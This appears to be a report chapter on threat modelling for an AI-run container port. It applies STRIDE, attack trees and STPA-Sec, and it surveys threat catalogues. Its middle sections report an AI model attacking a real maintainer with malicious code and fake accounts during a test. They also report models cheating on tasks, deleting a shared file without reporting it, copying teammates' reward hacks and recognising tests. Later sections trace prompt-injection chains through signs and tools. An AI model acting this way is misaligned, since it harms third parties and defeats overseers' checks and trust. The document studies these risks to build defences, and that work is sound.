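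Faster attacks also leave less time to respond. If the port's staff check alerts once an hour, an intruder who needs 16 minutes will finish before the next check nearly three times out of four. Forescout advises owners to decide in advance which defensive actions software may take by itself. The port could let software cut a vendor's remote connection immediately, but a person should decide whether to disconnect the substation, because disconnecting it could strand a container in mid-air.

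Evidence on AI-assisted attacks changes quickly and arrives late, so its date matters. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had apparently begun weeks before it was reported. These reports cover cyberattacks in general, but a threat model that relied on the September one would have been out of date within nine weeks.

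It therefore seems reasonable to review assumptions about AI every quarter, and sooner after a major test or incident. Forecasts also need an expiry date. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years, so an assessor who relies on it should record that the forecast expires in late 2028.

Rating every attacker at the highest skill level would be a poor response, because the ratings would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first. Forescout recommends ranking vulnerabilities by whether an attacker can reach the device, whether they can exploit it and how an attack would affect the industrial process. As exploitation gets easier, reachability and impact should count for more. The port should therefore secure the substation controller that its vendor can reach remotely before an isolated crane controller with a worse software flaw.

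## When should the AI system itself be treated as a possible threat?

Unlike an attacker who uses AI, the yard model doesn't have to break into the port, because the port has already given it working access to the vehicles. Security staff call a person in that position an insider, meaning someone who can do harm with access the organisation granted.

### Access, authority and knowledge

Physical security engineers describe an insider by their access, authority and knowledge. Suppose the port lets its yard model schedule maintenance as well as direct vehicles. The model is then an AI agent, which chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools.

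| Attribute | Human dispatcher | The port's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The control room, during a shift | The vehicle, work-order and maintenance systems, at all hours |
| Authority | Can send a vehicle or call out a technician | The same, for the whole yard at once |
| Knowledge | The yard's layout and routines | Site maps, lane closures, past work orders and which feeder supplies which crane |

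Authority is the easiest of these to underestimate. The agent can't handle equipment itself, but a technician will disconnect a transformer if the agent issues a work order for it, and a guard will open the substation gate for the contractor named on the order. If the agent schedules work on the main and backup feeders for the same night, the cranes lose power, even though each order looks routine on its own.

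Some of the usual defences against insiders, such as criminal record checks and the threat of prison, don't work on AI agents. Sites also require two people for dangerous actions, because two people are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same moment. This safeguard is weaker when two copies of one model fill those roles, since they could easily fail together.

An AI system should be listed as a threat source once it can choose among actions and at least one of those actions could cause harm before anyone checks it. The port's video analytics system doesn't meet these conditions because it can only raise an alert, so an assessor can treat it as a component that may fail or be deceived.

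### Error, manipulation and forbidden means

Suppose the agent sends a vehicle down lane 4 while a crew is repairing the lane and a container has to reach its ship by noon. The agent may have made an error because it never received the closure notice, in which case the port needs a better data feed. Or somebody may have manipulated the agent with a work order stating that the lane was open (prompt injection), in which case the port should stop accepting lane status from work orders.

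It is also possible that the agent had the closure notice and marked the repair as finished anyway, because that was the quickest way to meet the deadline. In that case, the agent was pursuing its task by forbidden means, and a better data feed wouldn't have prevented it. The port has to remove the agent's ability to edit repair records.

The crew faces the same danger in each case. To find out what happened, investigators need a log of everything the agent read and changed, stored where the agent can't alter it.

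A model that resists manipulation well can still use forbidden methods. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external benchmark of resistance to prompt injection. The same model was responsible for the most serious behaviour in an incident at AISI.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5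 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

According to Cyber Daily, AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The rate of 9 in 43 is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the attack could have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned to the moment before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary of the work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses instead of real internet access.

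After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually stated, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This small sample is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. An instruction in the user's own prompt might have worked better.

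Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The team describes the behaviour as "motivated reasoning" because every clearly invalid argument they found supported continuing the attack.

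Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the attack well. Anthropic's earlier incidents are closer to simple error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. But error wasn't the only cause even there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task as contributing problems, along with weak operational security.

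Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as those four. In most of them, the model probably had no opportunity to reach a real system, so the search doesn't show how often a model with live access would overstep.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether other models behaved like Mythos 5 by building 100 simulated hacking exercises and counting how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, including Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% or fewer.

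The low figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so they may be better behaved or only better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure has a different problem. In 89% of runs, the model stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Agents also break rules in work unrelated to hacking. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lowest, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)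 gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), "cheating" ranges from tampering with the scoring to crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free space in a shared software store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Similarly, an agent at the port told to free capacity at the substation might switch off refrigerated containers that still hold food.

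The port can't predict 16 incidents a day by multiplying 0.8% by its 2,000 daily moves, because the scenarios presumably offer chances to cheat that most moves don't. The nearly eightyfold difference between the best and worst models is more useful to a buyer. Capability isn't a reliable substitute for such a test. In a separate analysis of cheating in cyber evaluations, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

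Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see other agents' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Labelling the cheat "rejected" didn't stop most agents from copying it. So if the port used one agent per vehicle with a shared job log, its staff would need to remove a forbidden shortcut from the log as well as reject it.

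Reports from everyday users suggest the same thing. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which 17.2% involve destructive actions and 6.6% involve unauthorised access. These complaints are weaker evidence because nobody has verified them and people rarely post about agents that work as intended.

### From software to machinery

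All this evidence comes from software settings, and none of these tests put a model in charge of a robot or a simulated plant. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of threats to AI agents and lists cyber-physical risks among the open questions. The tests by Booz Allen and Forescout involved industrial equipment, but they measured what models could do when people directed them to attack, not whether a model would overstep during normal work.

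One result from AISI suggests that a yard agent could cause more trouble than an agent on the open internet, even though its fixed map and short list of commands leave it fewer shortcuts, which is a reason to expect less. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account, rather than the harm the attack would do. The port's agent would meet few such obstacles, because the port removed them so that the agent could do its job.

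The port's engineers could test this themselves by running the agent in a simulated yard with an impossible deadline and a closure record it can edit, then counting how often it edits the record. After 300 runs without an edit, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. The agent might also recognise the test, as some of AISI's models did.

### Is "insider" the right word?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model during a task.

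Others hold that the comparison wrongly attributes intent to software, and that hazard analysis is enough. In a hazard analysis, an engineer identifies which actions would be unsafe in which conditions, such as a vehicle entering a lane while a crew is in it. The engineer then designs a barrier against each, which works the same way whatever caused the action.

The evidence on intent is unsettled. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internals indicated that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably biased towards finishing its task, but they call this difficult to analyse. A threat model can be built without settling the question. Nadella's version of the insider comparison doesn't require malice either, since insiders who make mistakes or are compromised may mean no harm.

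Hazard analysis is the better starting point. An assessor who thinks in terms of loyalty may try to vet the agent by questioning it, which can fail badly. In AISI's replays, agents frequently carried out an attack that they had said, when asked, would harm real people. This happened with six of the seven models tested.

But a hazard analysis can go wrong if it treats unsafe actions as random faults. Suppose an automatic check wrongly approves 1% of dangerous requests. It will probably stop a faulty request submitted once, but an agent that keeps rewording a refused request, as a persistent attacker would, is more likely to get a version approved with each attempt. The agent might also split a large job into pieces too small to need approval. Analysts who plan for insider threats also ask who could bypass or disable a safeguard. At the port, they would use hazard analysis to list the dangerous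 actions, then check whether the agent could alter the records, settings or approvals that prevent them.

### Permissions, approvals and stopping

**Permissions.** The yard agent needs only to send vehicles to listed bays and propose times for maintenance, so the port should make it technically impossible for the agent to close a repair record, create accounts, change a speed limit or edit its own log. A written prohibition isn't a substitute, as the "DO NOT ATTACK" runs show. Withholding permissions protects against error, manipulation and the use of forbidden means. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) applies the same principle to its own test environments, which must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

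Permissions should also expire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, because some worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic started using the model internally. The port could begin with an agent that only recommends moves, then let it direct vehicles in one fenced area. It could renew the agent's access after reviewing the log.

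**Separate authority.** Some actions are dangerous enough that the agent should never be able to complete them alone, such as reopening a lane after repairs or restoring power to equipment that somebody has been working on. Industrial sites already have a good method for controlling power, in which each technician puts a personal padlock on the switch and removes it only when clear of the equipment, and even a persuasive work order cannot open the padlock. For reopening a lane, approval should come from the crew's supervisor, who can see whether the lane is empty, rather than from a second copy of the model.

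Some rules have to cover combinations of actions. For example, the maintenance system should refuse to take both substation feeders out of service at once, even if a person has approved each job separately.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the year's incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. Monitoring an agent's explanations is not enough. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified. The port's monitor should therefore raise an alarm on actions, such as repeated requests after a refusal or an attempt to change a closure record, whatever reason the agent gives.

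After the model is switched off, vehicles may continue to their last destinations, and technicians will still carry out the work orders it issued for the next day. A proper stop cancels the agent's credentials, suspends its orders and hands the vehicles to their local controllers. Those controllers move the vehicles off the rail crossing before halting them, while the crane operators lower any hanging containers. The agent must not be able to block or reverse the stop.

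Each vehicle's separate safety controller still handles emergency braking, because a dispatcher might need half a minute to react, and a vehicle at 20 km/h travels about 170 metres in that time. The dispatcher's stop is for a slower problem, an agent that should no longer be giving orders. The port should rehearse that stop with containers suspended and vehicles on the crossing.

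## How is an AI-controlled machine broken down to find threats?

Threat modellers divide a system into pieces small enough to examine one at a time, because staff who list threats from memory tend to list the ones they have already heard of. They can follow data through the system and check each step against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of software threat. They can also build an attack tree by starting from an attacker's goal and working back to the steps it requires. A third method, STPA-Sec, starts from the harm the owner can't accept and works back to the commands that could cause it.

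### Following the data

A data-flow diagram has four basic elements. A process is running code, a data store is a file or database, and an external entity is a person or system outside the owner's control. A data flow is information moving between any of these. At the port, a shipping company is an external entity, its work order is a data flow, the yard software is a process, and the record of lane closures is a data store. Security engineers then draw trust boundaries on the diagram.

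Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of the six threats:

| Threat | Meaning | Example at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | A rogue transmitter poses as the yard server |
| Tampering | Changing data or code | Someone alters a destination on its way to a vehicle |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | Nobody can show who reopened lane 4 |
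| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | An eavesdropper learns when a valuable container will move |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | Jamming cuts the vehicles' radio link |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one shouldn't have | A contractor who may view speed limits becomes able to change them |

The threats to consider depend on the type of element. Under the usual rules, a process can face all six STRIDE threats, but a data flow can face only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. An assessor can examine each element in the diagram or each interaction between elements. The second approach draws more attention to the places where data crosses a trust boundary.

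Analysts list no threats for an element that is missing from the diagram, and sensors are easy to leave out because none of the standard symbols clearly fits them. Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, added one symbol for physical links, such as microphones and motors, and another for interfaces, such as Wi-Fi and the debug ports that engineers use to test circuit boards. They then asked 26 computing students to analyse a small wearable robot. Of the students using ordinary diagrams, 42% drew the microphone and 8% drew the debug port, compared with 93% and 86% of those using the new symbols. The students with the new symbols also found more relevant attack scenarios, an average of 49.9 compared with 27.3.

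Some of that gain probably came from the drawing software, whose ready-made symbols for items such as microphones and debug ports acted as a checklist for the second group. The port's staff might get much of the same benefit by walking round a vehicle and listing every sensor, motor and socket before anyone starts to draw.

### Adapting STRIDE to AI

Ordinary STRIDE was designed for software that people write, so it doesn't prompt an assessor to consider how a model learned its behaviour. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) treats training data and trained models as assets with their own threats, and applies the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar farms. Data loggers at the farms sign each reading, which makes it hard for an attacker to add invented ones. But the energy company adds the labels the model learns from after the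 readings are signed, so someone with access to the company's platform could reverse a label without invalidating the signature.

The port would have the same weakness if it signed its transformer temperature readings but let staff mark them "normal" or "faulty" in an unprotected spreadsheet.

Prompt injection complicates the tampering category. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs AI agents, divides tampering into two types according to which boundary the attacker's data crosses. The first boundary is where the software assembles the model's prompt, and the second is where it runs tools or loads skills. A false sentence in a work order crosses the first. A replaced "drive to bay" routine crosses the second, so even a perfect filter on work orders would not stop it.

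### A robot, a server and a language model

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) gives the fullest STRIDE analysis of a robot controlled by a language model. The system it analyses has a ground robot, a nearby "edge" server and a language model in a cloud service. The server sends the model a prompt containing the operator's request, a description of the scene and the safety rules. The model returns a plan, which the server converts into commands for the robot.

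One trust boundary surrounds the server and the other surrounds the robot. The language model is outside both, and the team treats it as an untrusted adviser whose plans may be unsafe even if nobody has attacked it. They examine six crossings:

| Crossing | What passes | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and server | Requests and status reports | Someone uses a stolen login |
| Server and cloud model | Prompts and plans | An interceptor replaces a safe plan |
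| Fixed camera and server | Video | A false video source replaces the camera |
| Outside services and the server or model | Maps, weather, site information | A service returns false information |
| Server and robot, by radio | Commands and sensor data | An attacker replays an old command |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement and measurements | A misleading sign deceives the robot |

Nagaraja and colleagues sort the threats into three groups. Conventional threats are ordinary cyberattacks, such as stealing a password or intercepting a message. Adversarial threats, such as a printed patch, make a perception model misread its input. Conversational threats use language to make the language model follow the wrong instruction. For each group, the team used a different public catalogue of attacks, which the next section covers.

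The main finding is that the three groups of threats meet at the same crossings. On the radio link, for example, an attacker can alter a command, which is a conventional threat, or distort the sensor data on its way back, which is an adversarial one. The link also carries pictures from the robot's camera, and any text in them may reach the language model as an instruction. Encryption would protect the commands and data on the link, but it wouldn't help against a malicious sign in front of the camera. A team that assigned each crossing to a single specialist could easily miss threats from the other groups.

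Repudiation has one cause throughout the design, which is that no component keeps the tamper-resistant log that investigators would need after an accident.

### Three chains to an unsafe movement

The team also traced three attacks from entry to movement, because a list of threats at each crossing doesn't show how one threat leads to another.

An attack can start with a typed request. A malicious operator, or someone using the operator's account, types a harmful instruction. The user interface checks only its format, and the server adds it to the prompt. If the instruction overrides the prompt's safety rules, the model returns an unsafe plan. The server checks that the plan is correctly written and sends the commands to the robot. The design is weak because nothing between the operator and the robot independently checks what the plan would do. Safety depends entirely on the model's training,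 which the instruction is designed to defeat. The RoboPAIR and BadRobot jailbreaks described earlier are evidence from real robots that this attack can work.

An attacker puts a sign in view of the fixed camera. Software on the server turns the image into a written description of the scene and adds it to the prompt. The model may then treat the sign's words as an instruction. Nagaraja and colleagues call this weakness cross-modal translation, because an image becomes language. This attack can change the whole plan, whereas an attack on an object detector might only cause it to mislabel one barrier. The server could guard against this by passing on only each object's type and position, but the robot could not then read legitimate signs.

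An attack can come through an external tool. While preparing a plan, the cloud model consults an outside knowledge base that an attacker has altered. The entry states that the site has suspended obstacle avoidance in this area, and the model plans accordingly. The model's provider communicates directly with the knowledge base, so the server receives the finished plan with no sign of the lookup. The weakness is a boundary crossing that the robot's owner can't see or control. The owner could remove it by requiring every such lookup to go through the server.

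All three chains pass through the server's commands to the robot, so an independent check at that point could interrupt any of them. To keep a vehicle out of lane 4 during repairs, the check would need a record of lane closures that the attacker couldn't alter.

The study covers only one robot, so it doesn't show how an attack might spread through a fleet. The team traced the attack chains on a diagram and didn't test them on a physical machine. The published attacks behind the camera and tool chains hijacked language models rather than robots, though VicOne's flyer demonstration suggests that the camera chain is plausible. The study also excludes attacks on training data, such as the poisoned planner from Binghamton. The diagram leaves out the robot's manufacturer, so an assessor who copied it would miss the step in which Unitree's cloud service supplied the key to somebody else's robot.

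The study doesn't estimate likelihoods either, so an owner can't tell from it which chain to fix first.

### Attack trees

An attack tree can help to rank the routes an attacker could take. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps towards it branch out below. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node, but every branch at an AND node. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), attack trees go back to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991, which resemble the fault trees of safety engineering. By 2013 there were more than 30 variants.

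*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives rules for calculating costs. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because the attacker can choose, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. Nagaraja and colleagues drew a tree for the typed-request chain with three conditions under an AND node: the attacker must deliver the instruction, the model must produce an unsafe plan, and the checks must fail to stop it. The tree below adapts those conditions to the port, with invented costs.

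- **Goal: send a vehicle into a closed lane (OR)**
  - **Through the language model (AND)**
    - Deliver a work order (OR): open a customer account, $300, or steal a shipping company's login, $2,000
    - Find wording that produces the unsafe route: $1,000
    - Get past a check on the route: $0, because the port has none
  - **Through the radio link (AND)**
    - Obtain a transmitter: $3,000
    - Learn the command format: $5,000

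The language-model route costs $300 + $1,000 + $0 = $1,300, and the radio route costs $3,000 + $5,000 = $8,000, so an attacker who wants the cheaper route will use the language model.

Suppose the port adds an independent route check that would cost $20,000 to defeat. Attacking through the language model now costs $21,300, but the attacker can switch to the radio link for $8,000. The check has raised the cost of the cheapest attack by only $6,700, from $1,300 to $8,000, so the port should secure the radio link next.

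The costs also depend on who is attacking. A dismissed technician may already know the command format, which would reduce the cost of the radio route to $3,000. Schneier therefore recommends combining the tree with knowledge of the likely attackers' skill, money and willingness to take risks.

Combining probabilities takes more care than combining costs. If an attacker has a 50% chance of delivering the work order, a 40% chance of misleading the model and a 10% chance of getting past the check, multiplying these gives an overall chance of 2%. That is correct only if the 10% still applies after the model has been misled. If the check is a second language model reading the same work order, wording that misled the first might get past the second 80% of the time, which would raise the overall chance to 16%.

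Assessors often use ratings when nobody has good figures. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built attack trees for a healthcare system, rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and multiplied the two. They scored each risk by its most plausible attack path so that many far-fetched paths wouldn't inflate the result. But on their scales, an attack that is trivial to carry out and affects only the user interface (5 × 1) scores the same as a rare attack that threatens lives (1 × 5). A port that ranked its threats by the product alone could give a defaced screen the same priority as a possible death.

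### Starting from the losses

STPA-Sec is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method for analysing safety hazards. Leveson and Thomas set out the steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). An assessor first lists the losses that the owner can't accept, such as a worker's death, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would cause a loss in the worst conditions. A vehicle being too close to a person is a hazard, while a LiDAR failure is only a possible cause of one.

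The assessor then draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. At the port, the yard server's model might show lane 4 as empty. Next, the assessor works out when each command would be unsafe, and finally what could cause an unsafe command. STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to this last step.

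A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the "move forward" command that the yard server sends to a vehicle. It covers two hazards: a vehicle too close to a person or object (H1), and a vehicle standing on the rail crossing when a train is due (H2).

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | The server sends "move forward" while a crew is in the lane ahead | H1 | Missing closure notice; forged work order |
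| Withheld | The server doesn't send it while the vehicle is on the crossing and a train is due | H2 | Server fault; a security filter that blocks the command |
| Mistimed | The server sends it after another vehicle has entered the junction | H1 | Slow software; an attacker overloading the server |
| Held too long | The server keeps sending it after the vehicle has reached the end of its bay | H1 | Faulty position sensor; GPS spoofing |

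Each entry needs a context, such as "while a crew is in the lane ahead", because engineers wouldn't include a command that was always unsafe. The right command can also have the wrong content, such as 50 metres instead of 5. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, lists inappropriate content among the problems to check.

The last row applies only to commands that continue until something ends them. At 20 km/h, a vehicle travels about 11 metres in the two seconds it might take to notice a lost stop signal. The port could reduce this danger by making each "move forward" command expire after a short distance, but an expired command could leave a vehicle on the crossing, which is the danger in the "withheld" row. A better rule is that a vehicle may enter the crossing only when the space beyond is free and the vehicle has permission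 to drive all the way across. This rule works whether the next command is missing because of a fault, a jammer or an overly strict filter.

STPA is harder to apply to a trained model than to ordinary control software, because engineers can't read the model's process model or decision rules. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, notes that the usual steps need to be reinterpreted for this reason. The port can still write down when "move forward" would be unsafe, but it has to test the model to learn when the model would send that command.

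### What each method leaves out

The security filter in the "withheld" row is the clearest example of what STRIDE can miss. The filter is working as designed, the sender is genuine and nobody has altered the message, so a search for the six threats gives an assessor little reason to think about a train. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. STRIDE would lead an assessor to radio jamming, which is denial of service. Nagaraja and colleagues noted that a jammed robot could continue its last action indefinitely, but physical safety was an explicit aim of their study, and STRIDE alone doesn't include that aim.

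STRIDE works better for threats that don't change a command. Someone who listens to the radio link to learn when a container of electronics will move doesn't make any vehicle act unsafely, so the table for "move forward" doesn't include that threat. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, list confidentiality among STPA-Sec's gaps, along with weak guidance on deliberate causes and little attention to data exchanges that aren't part of process control. Their version replaces the control structure with a diagram of functions and the data that passes between them. When they tried both versions on a Bluetooth car key, theirs identified more information-related problems.

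STPA-Sec also gives little help in working out how an attacker would take over a controller. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applies the three methods to the system that pumps water into a ship's ballast tanks to keep it stable. Its STPA-Sec analysis lists 17 unsafe control actions for the single command "start pump". That count is too high, because many entries are causes rather than contexts, and three appear twice. For example, "The engine controller is compromised by an external hacker" is listed both for giving the command and for withholding it. The entry doesn't explain how the hacker got in, whereas STRIDE leads an assessor to more specific possibilities, such as malware on a service engineer's USB stick.

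Sahay and colleagues recommend feeding the threats found with STRIDE into STPA-Sec. The port could instead begin with STPA-Sec to identify the commands that can hurt someone, then apply STRIDE to every crossing those commands and their feedback pass through. The port would still need to check the rest of the diagram for information disclosure, because a thief planning to steal a container may want only the schedule.

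## Which threat catalogues cover which parts of the system?

Nagaraja and colleagues needed three public catalogues to analyse one robot, one for each group of threats. The port also has a substation, a fence and locked cabinets, and no published catalogue covers them all. The port's assessor therefore needs to know which attacks each catalogue leaves out.

### Catalogues, taxonomies and methods

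A catalogue is a list of known attacks, a taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting them, and a method is a procedure for finding them. A catalogue contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of or recorded, so finding no match shows only that no listed attack fits. A taxonomy can prompt wider questions. For example, a "poisoning" category would lead the port to ask who can alter the yard model's training data. Neither a catalogue nor a taxonomy would be likely to reveal the case of the vehicle stranded on the rail crossing by an overly strict security filter. That case came from STPA-Sec, a method that starts from the harm.

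Some publications combine a threat catalogue with a method. EMB3D catalogues threats to embedded devices (small computers built into other equipment) and includes a short method for assessing a device. According to MITRE, an assessor lists the device's features, looks up the threats linked to each one, and decides whether the device is vulnerable or protected. For instance, if a yard vehicle's controller has a test port, the assessor looks up the threats that test ports create.

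### Eight lists and the evidence behind them

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes the first five lists in this table.

| List | Release | What an entry describes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK Enterprise | v20, October 2026 | An intruder's action in a business network | Real intrusions |
| ATT&CK for ICS | v20, October 2026 | An intruder's action in an industrial network | Real intrusions |
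| ATLAS | May 2026 | An attacker's action against an AI system | Incidents, exercises and research |
| EMB3D | 2.0.2, June 2026 | A threat that a device's feature makes possible | Incidents, demonstrations and theory |
| Embedded Systems Threat Matrix (ESTM) | 3.0, August 2025 | An attacker's action against an embedded system | Known weaknesses, demonstrations and theory |
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | A class of attack on machine learning | Published research |
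| OWASP Top 10 for language model applications | 2025 | A common risk in such applications | Contributors' judgement |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | December 2025 | A common risk in AI agents | Contributors' judgement |

ATT&CK lists the techniques intruders use and groups them by tactic, the aim a technique serves, such as getting into a network. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", so an entry is good evidence that attackers use a technique, but it may be added late. In May 2026, Dragos reported the AI-assisted intrusion in Mexico, and ATT&CK added it in October, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The same release also added attacks on US water utilities and put AI-focused techniques in the Enterprise list.

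The evidence about attacks on industrial sites is much thinner. The Enterprise list has 227 techniques and profiles of 178 attacker groups, while the industrial list has 78 techniques and 14 groups. A technique's absence from the industrial list may mean only that nobody has caught an attacker using it.

ATLAS applies the same structure to AI. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 101 in May 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a move to monthly releases.

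CyberDefenders slightly overstates the evidence when it calls the ATLAS case studies "real attacks on real systems", since its opening example is an exercise in which Microsoft staff attacked one of the company's internal models. Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded the evidence for each technique, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in research. An assessor who wants to know what attackers do in practice should first filter out the techniques graded "feasible".

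ATLAS's contributors may also influence what it covers. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for helping with the latest phase, including five banks but only one major maker of industrial controllers, Siemens. The project's first practice scenarios for defenders involved prompt injection attacks on office chatbots.

MITRE's *EMB3D Threats Enumeration* divides EMB3D's 81 threats into hardware, system software, application software and networking. MITRE's *Version History* shows that the threats last changed in April 2025, and the June 2026 release changed none of them. This is less of a problem than it would be for ATLAS, because test ports and default passwords change more slowly than language models.

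ESTM is less well known but fills an important gap. MITRE developed it with a US Air Force office and announced it publicly in January 2026. MITRE's *The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix* lists 218 techniques, including some for interfering with sensor signals, and deliberately covers attacks not yet widely observed. It offers no specific advice on countermeasures, so the port would have to find that elsewhere.

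NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy and glossary that sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. NIST does not present it as exhaustive. The OWASP lists, published by a non-profit foundation that works on software security, are meant to set priorities, so each has only ten entries. A risk ranked eleventh would be left out, however serious it was for a port.

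The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also publishes a framework on AI threats. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as guidance that links risks to safeguards and stages of development, not as a collection of known weaknesses. The port can use it to plan safeguards, but it has no individual entries to match against the events below.

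### Five events at the port

Five invented events show where the lists differ:

- Counterfeit GPS signals put a yard vehicle four metres out of position.
- The language model treats the words on a sign as an instruction.
- An intruder uses a default password to change a PLC setting, raising the temperature at which the transformer's cooling fans start.
- The vehicle manufacturer sends out a model update with a hidden trigger.
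- Someone opens a patrol robot's casing and connects a laptop to its test port.

The table gives the closest entry in each list. A dash means that the list has no close match.

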